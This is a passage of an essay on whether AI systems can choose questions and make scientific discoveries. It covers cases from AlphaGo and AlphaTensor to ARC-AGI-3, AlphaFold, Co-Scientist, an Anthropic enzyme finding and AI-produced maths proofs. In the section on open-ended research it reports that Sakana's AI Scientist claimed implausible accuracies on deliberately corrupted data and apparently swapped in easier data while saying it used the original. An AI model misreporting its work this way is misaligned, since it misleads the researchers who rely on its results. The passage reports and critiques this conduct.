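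Halina thinks AlphaGo has a counterpart of the first ability. Its search tries out moves in simulation, including moves outside its past experience, before it plays one. AlphaGo lacks the second ability. For example, human players can adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners, but AlphaGo can't play it successfully. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has the same limitation. It uses one learning method for all three games but has to learn each from scratch, and nothing it learns about shogi helps it with Go.

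Halina nevertheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, the most radical of Margaret Boden's three types. Go players are taught the proverb that the second line is "the route to defeat", but AlphaGo sometimes crawled along it to its advantage. It also left local exchanges before professionals considered them finished. Halina suggests that proverbs help people learn but also make some moves hard to see, and that AlphaGo did not have this handicap.

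Whether AlphaGo transformed the conceptual space of Go depends on how that space is defined. If it is the set of games that the rules allow, AlphaGo only explored it. Halina uses Boden's definition of a space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. By that definition AlphaGo did transform the space, because professionals now think about Go differently. Thomas Wolf, who said that matching Einstein would mean inventing Go, is using the first definition. Both descriptions of AlphaGo are accurate, but Halina's is closer to what usually happens in science, where researchers change their ideas about nature without changing its rules.

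### What people learned from the machines

In *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli (2023) built a program that taught itself the board game Othello in much the same way that AlphaGo Zero learned Go. He concluded that such programs are not scientists because they can't pass on what they have found. He argues that knowledge has to be something people can receive, and that AlphaGo "cannot write a book on Go".

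People learned from it anyway. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015 and then helped test it, rose from 633rd in the world to about 300th within months, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. He is only one player and may have improved for other reasons. Minkyu Shin and colleagues provided much better evidence in 2023. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Professionals' moves improved significantly after programs surpassed people. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were more likely than before to be good.

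Because a program did the grading, players who copied programs would score well. But these programs beat every human, so their estimates are a reasonable measure of what wins games. The new moves are harder to explain by imitation alone, although the study can't separate what players worked out themselves from what they had seen programs play.

Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that were absent from human games but that another network could learn from examples, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally attempted new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The sample was very small, and practice may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that at least some of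 AlphaZero's knowledge was new to people and that they could learn it.

In both games, people carried out the last of the four steps of discovery, recognising why the machine's answers mattered. As Norelli rightly says, AlphaGo did not explain its moves, so professionals had to work out the reasons by studying its games, much as scientists have to explain nature by studying it.

### AlphaTensor: turning a scientific problem into a game

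In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Computers spend much of their time on this task. Multiplying two numbers usually takes a computer more work than adding them, so mathematicians look for methods that need fewer multiplications. For example, *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd* takes four multiplications, but (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) gives the same answer with one.

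The standard method of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applied recursively, his method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi's team turned the search for such methods into a single-player game and called their program AlphaTensor. The game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that records which products the answer requires. For 2 × 2 matrices, it is a 4 × 4 × 4 block containing eight ones and 56 zeros. Each move subtracts a block of a particular simple form, which corresponds to one multiplication. The player wins by reducing every number to zero and loses a point for each move. The shortest possible game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. The school method takes eight moves, removing a single one each time, while Strassen's takes seven.

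AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which computer scientists use but most engineers do not. Later AI systems have made progress with other kinds of numbers. AlphaTensor also reduced the fewest known multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76 in ordinary arithmetic.

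AlphaTensor made a real mathematical discovery using the methods of AlphaZero, so a game-playing system can do more than play games. But people designed the game. Fawzi and colleagues chose the problem, the permitted moves and the penalty, and they changed the reward to include running time when they wanted methods that ran fast on a particular chip. Mathematicians had known for decades that shorter ways of breaking up the block mean faster methods, and they had posed the question precisely, but they could not find the answers that AlphaTensor found. A sceptic would therefore overstate the human share by saying that the insight lay in seeing a mathematical problem as a game.

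### Games with a hidden goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the player, unlike AlphaTensor, isn't told what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, built a set of small video games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions. It has to experiment to learn what the keys do, what the objects are and what completes a level. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

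For each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. So people can solve all the games, though a typical person might not solve every one.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in 10 actions, an AI system scores 100% for the level if it also takes 10, (10/20)² = 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. A low score can mean either that the system failed or that it succeeded but used far more actions than people typically need.

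When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Scores rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what information it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

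| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | official test at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize published both Astra scores, which were records at the time, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different setups. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, and the gain is still very large.

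Memory explains much of the rest. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting switched off. OpenAI had found something similar in July and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Some of the early failures apparently happened because the models lost their earlier reasoning as they played.

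In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. Astra wrote compact notes on the rules it had inferred, using shorthand it invented. In a separate setup where it could run code, it treated one game as a maze and wrote a program to solve it, then wrote more programs when it met guards and moving patrols.

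Practice on similar games might account for some of this. ARC Prize suspects that developers' models were trained on a lot of material resembling its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore keeps most games private and makes them different from the public ones, which limits the advantage of practice but can't rule it out.

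Even so, Astra did much of what Halina found missing in AlphaGo. One model handled dozens of unfamiliar games without retraining for each, and used general ideas about objects, movement and obstacles. Her analysis is still right about AlphaGo but no longer describes the limits of AI.

### Working out a goal and choosing one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and defines it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. The results count against a simple version of the sceptics' third premise, that a system can pursue only a target somebody has specified. Astra worked out what completing a level involved without being told, and then did it.

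The instructions for the official test include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The player has to discover what counts as winning, but someone else has already decided that it should try to win. The winning condition is also in the game's code before play begins, and the game confirms a correct guess by moving on to the next level. Lavoisier had to work out that the weights before and after a reaction should balance, which is a little like inferring a hidden rule. But he received no automatic confirmation when he was right, and he had first decided that the chemistry of air deserved years of his life.

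The scoring would even penalise a player that chose its own goals. Suppose a system has worked out how to finish a level in 10 actions, the same as the human baseline, but spends another 10 finding out whether it can trap one of the patrols. Its score for the level falls from 100% to 25%. That makes sense for a test of how efficiently a system learns, but it means we can't tell from a perfect score whether the system would ever wonder about the patrols.

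ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals", and is considering how to test open-ended innovation next. Such a test would need environments with no win condition, and people or other systems would have to judge whether the questions the player chose to investigate were worth the effort.

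## AI in the natural sciences: who chose the question?

Natural science has no win condition, so someone has to decide what an experiment is for. In the older cases of AI in the sciences, people made that decision. They took three of the four steps of discovery by choosing the question, setting the standard of success and recognising why the answer mattered, while the AI system only found the answer.

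### Systems with a fixed target

AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds, which largely determines what the protein can do. DeepMind entered it in the field's prediction competition, whose organisers use proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet described in print. The main score is an average of four percentages:

score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

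Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, and *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a program places 60% within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all within 8, it scores about 84. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

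AlphaFold was a breakthrough, but people had chosen its question and the standard for judging its answers long before it existed. They had also supplied its training data, from decades of experiments that cost about $20 billion, according to Quanta Magazine. People also had to work out what the predicted shapes meant, because a protein's shape does not directly show how it works, such as whether it will bind to a particular antibody. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, now designs proteins knowing how they will fold, which gives him a head start on finding out what they do.

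GNoME, which DeepMind announced in November 2023, looked for new crystals, and its standard of success was stability. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other materials made from the same elements has a lower energy. For example, a crystal with an energy of −2.0 units per atom should not break down if the best competing mixture has an energy of −1.9. A neural network estimated the energies of candidate crystals, and a slower physical calculation checked the promising ones. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new structures and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable.

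Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined DeepMind's list of predicted compounds in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variants of known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that few people would use in a material. DeepMind defended its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted structures.

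Both sides can be right, because a crystal can exist as predicted and still be useless. DeepMind's researchers judged crystals by their stability, which a computer can calculate much more easily than usefulness. The critics are therefore mostly objecting to a choice the researchers made.

Mario Krenn's program Melvin also had a target, but its answer surprised the people who had set that target. In 2014 Krenn and his fellow doctoral students in Vienna had spent months at a blackboard trying to design an experiment to observe a particular quantum state. Krenn had read about an IBM program that invented recipes, and he thought a computer might combine lasers, crystals and mirrors in a similar way. He left Melvin running overnight and had a design by morning.

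His adviser, Anton Zeilinger, liked the design but found it counterintuitive, because the arrangement was asymmetric and the state they wanted was symmetric. He suspected that some bias had kept the group from seeing it. Getting the experiment to work took four more years. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, notes similar cases in which scientists first dismissed machine-designed experiments as impossible and later found that they worked.

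Specialists in Vienna seem to have missed a discovery because of their habits, although sceptics treat specialisation as a source of discoveries. The program Melvin did not have those habits, but it also could not determine which quantum states were worth producing. Krenn told Quanta that it was very difficult to see how such programs could produce a paradigm shift like Einstein's. He was still optimistic about building a creative machine, partly because nobody fully understands how people have such insights either.

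### Systems that propose hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research question and proposes answers and ways to test them. Its agents generate, debate and rank hypotheses, and refine the best. In one of Google's trials, it suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists decided which suggestions to test, and some of the drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This is an early stage of testing, and many drugs that get this far fail in patients.

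In a better-known trial, two microbiologists at Imperial College London, José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, asked Co-Scientist how a type of virus spreads its genetic material. The question matters because bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance through such transfers. The two had already found the answer in their laboratories but had not published it. Co-Scientist gave them several weaker ideas along with the hypothesis they had tested and found to be correct.

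The answer was unpublished, so the system could not have looked it up. Penadés thought it had assembled pieces already scattered through the literature and worked out which piece came next. That is still an achievement, since he and Costa had taken far longer to reach the answer. Costa thought his intuition had kept him in a rut, and Zeilinger thought much the same of his group.

The trial provides less evidence about choosing questions. Penadés called asking a question "the most valuable thing" and did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one. People who know the answer may also write a question that hints at it, by including the facts that turned out to matter and leaving out the distractions. Afterwards the two microbiologists had their doctoral students and postdocs review the system's other ideas, so people still did much of the work of separating good hypotheses from bad.

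Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, took over more of the process. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. Human scientists carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed further tests. The most promising candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. FutureHouse's reported evidence came from cells in a laboratory rather than from patients.

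"How can we treat this disease?" is too broad a question to investigate, and Robin narrowed it to one that a laboratory could test. Much of what scientists call choosing a question is this kind of narrowing, so it is hard to say that Robin chose nothing. But FutureHouse's scientists had decided that this disease deserved the effort, and Robin had no opportunity to disagree.

### Tests of open-ended research

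Sakana AI's AI Scientist goes further and chooses its own topics within a field, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 the company submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers assessed them without knowing which papers a machine had written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

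Independent tests produced much worse results. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in one evaluation of the AI Scientist's first version, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested the second version on data to which they had deliberately added errors, making perfect accuracy impossible. Undark reports that the system claimed accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%. In some cases, it had apparently invented easier data and reported using the original data.

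Peer review is also a weak test of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can generate many papers cheaply and report only the ones that reviewers accept. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the papers accepted by the first. One successful workshop paper out of three therefore shows that the AI Scientist can produce acceptable work, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

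In *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025), Ding and Li gave ChatGPT a simulated genetics laboratory. They concluded that it made only incremental discoveries and could not form truly original hypotheses or notice anomalies in its results. It was also overconfident, treating its work as a complete success.

Part of this verdict is now out of date because of newer models. In January 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He and his colleagues wanted to prove a conjecture about gluon amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours.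 The physicists then spent a week working through the proof and checking the calculations by hand.

Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who works at OpenAI, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger was more cautious about how much work it had saved them. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," he said, but they might also never have found it. He had picked a problem that a determined group of people had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. The models' success therefore shows how much better they had become at finding answers, but it is little evidence of whether they could have found the problem.

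The strongest evidence that open-ended research is still difficult for AI comes from Kirgis and colleagues. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. One was how to control the personas that a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when data in tables have changed too much for a particular kind of model to handle reliably. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 to spend on the language model and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

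Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, though most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on it. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents went wrong in judging the evidence. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

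The agents gave up ambitious ideas too quickly and then stayed too long with weak ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. This suggests that a rule against changing direction, like the one in Du and Chung's community of agents, would solve only the first problem.

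This test was small, with two papers, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably does not fully explain them. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. In one respect the result does not fit the sceptics' argument, because people had already supplied the questions and the agents still failed. The agents struggled to decide what would count as a good enough answer when they had no score to guide them.

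### The enzyme system that Anthropic credited to Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in which an AI system made more of the early decisions. The company's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They did not define "interesting". About 950 agents spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500, then narrowed those to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

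One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of the enzymes sits next to a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. It recognised that the pattern resembled CRISPR, counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that researchers already knew about the enzyme, and that Claude's contribution was to see that the DNA around its gene might matter. Human scientists then found in the laboratory that the cell's machinery copies the repeats into separate short RNAs, which is also the first step in how CRISPR repeats work.

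This is the kind of anomaly that Ding and Li's model could not detect. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares it to the discovery of CRISPR, which also began when somebody noticed an unusual repeat. The comparison is partly fair, but researchers first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and did not turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012. Nobody knows yet what the new system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Dario Amodei also called the finding preliminary, although he suggested it might lead to gene therapies.

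A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with Claude. Mestre may well have a good claim to have found the system first. Whether his conversations with Claude reached the model that made Anthropic's discovery is a separate question.

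Only the second affects what the case shows about machines. If Claude found the pattern independently, the case resembles the Co-Scientist trial, in which a machine reached a result that specialists had reached but not published. If Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's earlier work, its apparent insight might have been recall. Anthropic says that it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Claude had used Mestre's work. The discovery was therefore probably independent, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

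On that assumption, the case is the best evidence in the natural sciences against the claim that a machine cannot judge what is interesting. People chose the type of enzyme, and they had good reason to look there because bacteria and viruses had long yielded useful enzymes. But Claude chose the lead without being given a formula for doing so. One success does not show how good its judgement is in general. To assess that, specialists would need to examine the other 19 candidates and a sample of those the agents rejected.

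### A theory of quantum gravity

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. Physicists have tried for decades to bring gravity into quantum mechanics, but the usual calculations produce infinities that they cannot remove. In November 2026, Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, proposed a way round this in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He starts from a region of spacetime bounded by the paths light can take out of one event and into a later one. He solves part of Einstein's equations on that boundary before applying the rules of quantum mechanics.

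His main check is a process in which a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, appears and disappears. The usual method treats the strength of gravity as a small number and calculates one power of it at a time, which gives an infinite answer here. Chandrasekaran reports a finite one. A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen. The area under the curve

1 / (*x* (1 + *Gx*))

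from *x* = 1 onwards is ln((1 + *G*)/*G*), which is about 2.4 when *G* is 0.1. But if someone decides that *G* is small and drops the term *Gx* at the start, the curve becomes 1/*x*, and the area under it is infinite. The infinity comes from making the approximation too early.

Chandrasekaran also reports that his construction reproduces the known formula for black hole entropy and, on large scales, Einstein's equations with a first quantum correction. He worked with GPT-6 Astra for several months, using about 400 million tokens (word fragments). In a talk about another of his projects, he said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the agents develop calculations and check arguments. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), which reports the talk, also quotes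 his view that human judgement is needed to tell whether a result is legitimate.

Other physicists quickly criticised the preprint. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that it did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed it as a publicity stunt for OpenAI and said he had seen thousands of papers make similar claims, none of which held up. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was struck by the amount of material, which he thought would once have taken years to produce.

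The technical objections are more informative than the insults. One critique, which the Russian site iXBT summarises in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), is that the theory must both give finite answers and respect a basic symmetry of general relativity, that the laws of physics do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says that the preprint assumes this symmetry as an axiom without proving that a consistent theory satisfying all its axioms exists. The preprint does claim in an appendix that its formulation of gravity satisfies a set of axioms, so specialists will have to judge whether this argument answers the objection.

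The preprint has limits. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* explains that it describes space without matter, relies at one important point on a step labelled heuristic in a footnote, and offers nothing that can currently be measured. Xataka also mentions that Oppenheim supports a rival theory, but that does not make his objections wrong.

It is too early to call the preprint a discovery. Even if it is correct, it will not show that a machine can choose a question, because Chandrasekaran chose this one, which is among the most famous in physics. An error would not show much about machines either, since many theories of quantum gravity that people developed without them have also failed.

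A less publicised paper is more relevant to specialisation. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid of points so that a computer can handle the equations. This works well for the force that holds nuclei together, but in fifty years nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to do it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, proposed a strategy for extending a 1998 result, revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and published a proof that he described as led by Astra. In the blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit observed that Craig had apparently never written about this subject before and was using AI to supply some of the expertise he lacked. If the proof holds up, Craig was able to pick a question outside his field because he did not have to spend years learning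 the subject first.

### Who took each step

| Case | Choosing the question | Setting the standard | Finding the answer | Recognising why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | People | People | Machine | People |
| GNoME | People | People | Machine | People, who disagree |
| Melvin | People | People | Machine | People |
| Co-Scientist on viruses | People | People | People first, then machine | People |
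| Robin | People chose the disease, machine the approach | Both | Both | Both, so far only in cells |
| The AI Scientist | Machine, within a field | Reviewers | Machine, unreliably | Reviewers |
| Ding and Li's test | People | People | Machine, in small steps | Machine missed anomalies |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | People | People | Machine failed | People |
| Gluon amplitudes | People | People | Machine | People |
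| Enzyme system | People chose the enzyme type, machine the lead | Machine, from the word "interesting" | Machine, then people in the laboratory | Machine saw the likeness to CRISPR; function unknown |
| Quantum gravity | A person | A person | Both | Disputed |

The table does not show differences of scale. Robin's choice of a way to treat a disease and the AI Scientist's choice of a topic both count as choosing a question, but neither is comparable to Lavoisier's decision that air belonged in chemistry. The table also shows each step as happening only once, so it leaves out revision, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents were particularly bad at.

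### When new observations are the limit

Even a flawless theory of quantum gravity would need evidence. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a physicist who has helped to train AI models, argues that neither a computer nor a theorist can settle a question about nature by reasoning alone. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, of about 43 arcseconds a century, that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists also wanted to test a prediction, and in 1919 astronomers at a solar eclipse checked whether the Sun bends starlight by twice the amount that a Newtonian estimate gives. Chandrasekaran's agreement with the formula for black-hole entropy is weaker support than Mercury's orbit was, because nobody has measured that entropy.

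Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, make a similar argument about their field. Astronomy mostly advances when a new instrument, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, produces data that do not fit existing theory. Programs that rediscover Newton's laws have had little influence on astronomers, because finding basic equations is seldom the obstacle. Astronomers know the forces that shape a galaxy, for example, but do not understand how those forces produced the galaxies they see.

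A shortage of observations also limits what a machine can learn. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta that few fields have anything like AlphaFold's data, and that researchers will have to "get back to the bench and do more experiments". For example, AI systems using rich records of past weather have begun to outperform traditional forecasts for some tasks, but records of long-term climate are much scarcer and the patterns in them are changing.

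This is a strong argument against forecasts that AI will compress a century of science into a few years, at least in fields where each observation is slow or expensive. It gives much weaker support to the claim that machines cannot make breakthroughs, because human scientists depend on observations too. Some important observations are also already in archives, unexamined. Anthropic's agents found their repeats in public databases, and Ting and colleagues accept that machine learning is good at finding what astronomers have missed in old data. Machines may also help to produce new observations, if any of the gravitational-wave detectors that Krenn's team designed with AI proves worth building.

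Because observations are expensive, choosing which ideas to pursue matters more. Ting and colleagues quote the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who wrote that hypotheses arrive in an overwhelming flood and that testing each one takes so much time, energy and money that economy has to come before everything else. AI has made hypotheses far easier to produce, but experiments have not become easier to run to the same extent. A laboratory that can test 20 ideas a year will test half of them if its scientists think of 40. If a machine gives it 3,500, as many as Claude's agents had before they made their final selection, it can test only one in 175. Poor judgement about which ideas to test could then easily waste the whole year, whereas it does limited harm when the laboratory can test half of them.

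Ting and colleagues worry that scientists will then drift towards whatever AI makes easy, without deciding that it is important. The danger is greatest where a wrong choice wastes months of telescope or laboratory time. Mathematicians avoid most of that waste because they can check a proof without making observations.

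## Mathematics: machines that solve problems people have posed

A mathematical proof starts from agreed assumptions and reaches its conclusion by steps that a reader can check without equipment, though checking can take years. In 2013 the number theorist Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes (11, for example, is 3 + 3 + 5). He had to repair some early problems, and his argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

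### What a Lean proof guarantees

Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to rewrite it in a formal language such as Lean, in steps small enough to verify mechanically. This used to take experts so long that they formalised few proofs. AI systems now do much of the rewriting. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and by November the company said it could do this in 30 hours.

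If Lean accepts a file, the theorem in it follows from the file's definitions and assumptions, but it may be the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes by showing that for every number *n* there is a larger prime. If they leave out the word "prime", Lean will accept a proof that *n* + 1 is larger than *n*. So people still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof has no unfinished steps or extra assumptions.

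Checking a formal statement is far less work than reading the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a reader has to check 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages for the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026). Lean does not check whether a paper in ordinary language contains the same argument as the code, or whether the result is new or important.

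A developer can turn Lean's proof check into an objective function that gives 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for anything else. This function gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same score as a proof that *n* + 1 is larger than *n*, so it does not help anyone choose what to prove.

Earlier systems, such as DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, used scores that measured how good an answer was. FunSearch found the bin-packing rule. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs, as Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The systems behind the results of 2026 write proofs, so people can give them questions whose partial answers have no obvious score.

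### From the unit-distance problem to Navier–Stokes

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid, for instance, give 12 such pairs. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows no faster than *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. This contradicts the conjecture because any fixed δ, however small, eventually exceeds a quantity that shrinks towards zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

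Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom OpenAI had asked to verify the proof, called it the one interesting result AI had so far produced autonomously, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The success was not pure luck, since the model got the right answer in half the runs when OpenAI's team ran the same prompt several times, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*.

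The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved this problem in 88 hours, with thousands of agents working in parallel (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). The agents resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force in a proof that the flow breaks down.

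How much of the approach came from the machine is disputed. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach the two had developed over months. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

OpenAI also published a Lean proof of the result, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

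### Four thousand problems and 372 families of results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. A family may contain a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, using on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

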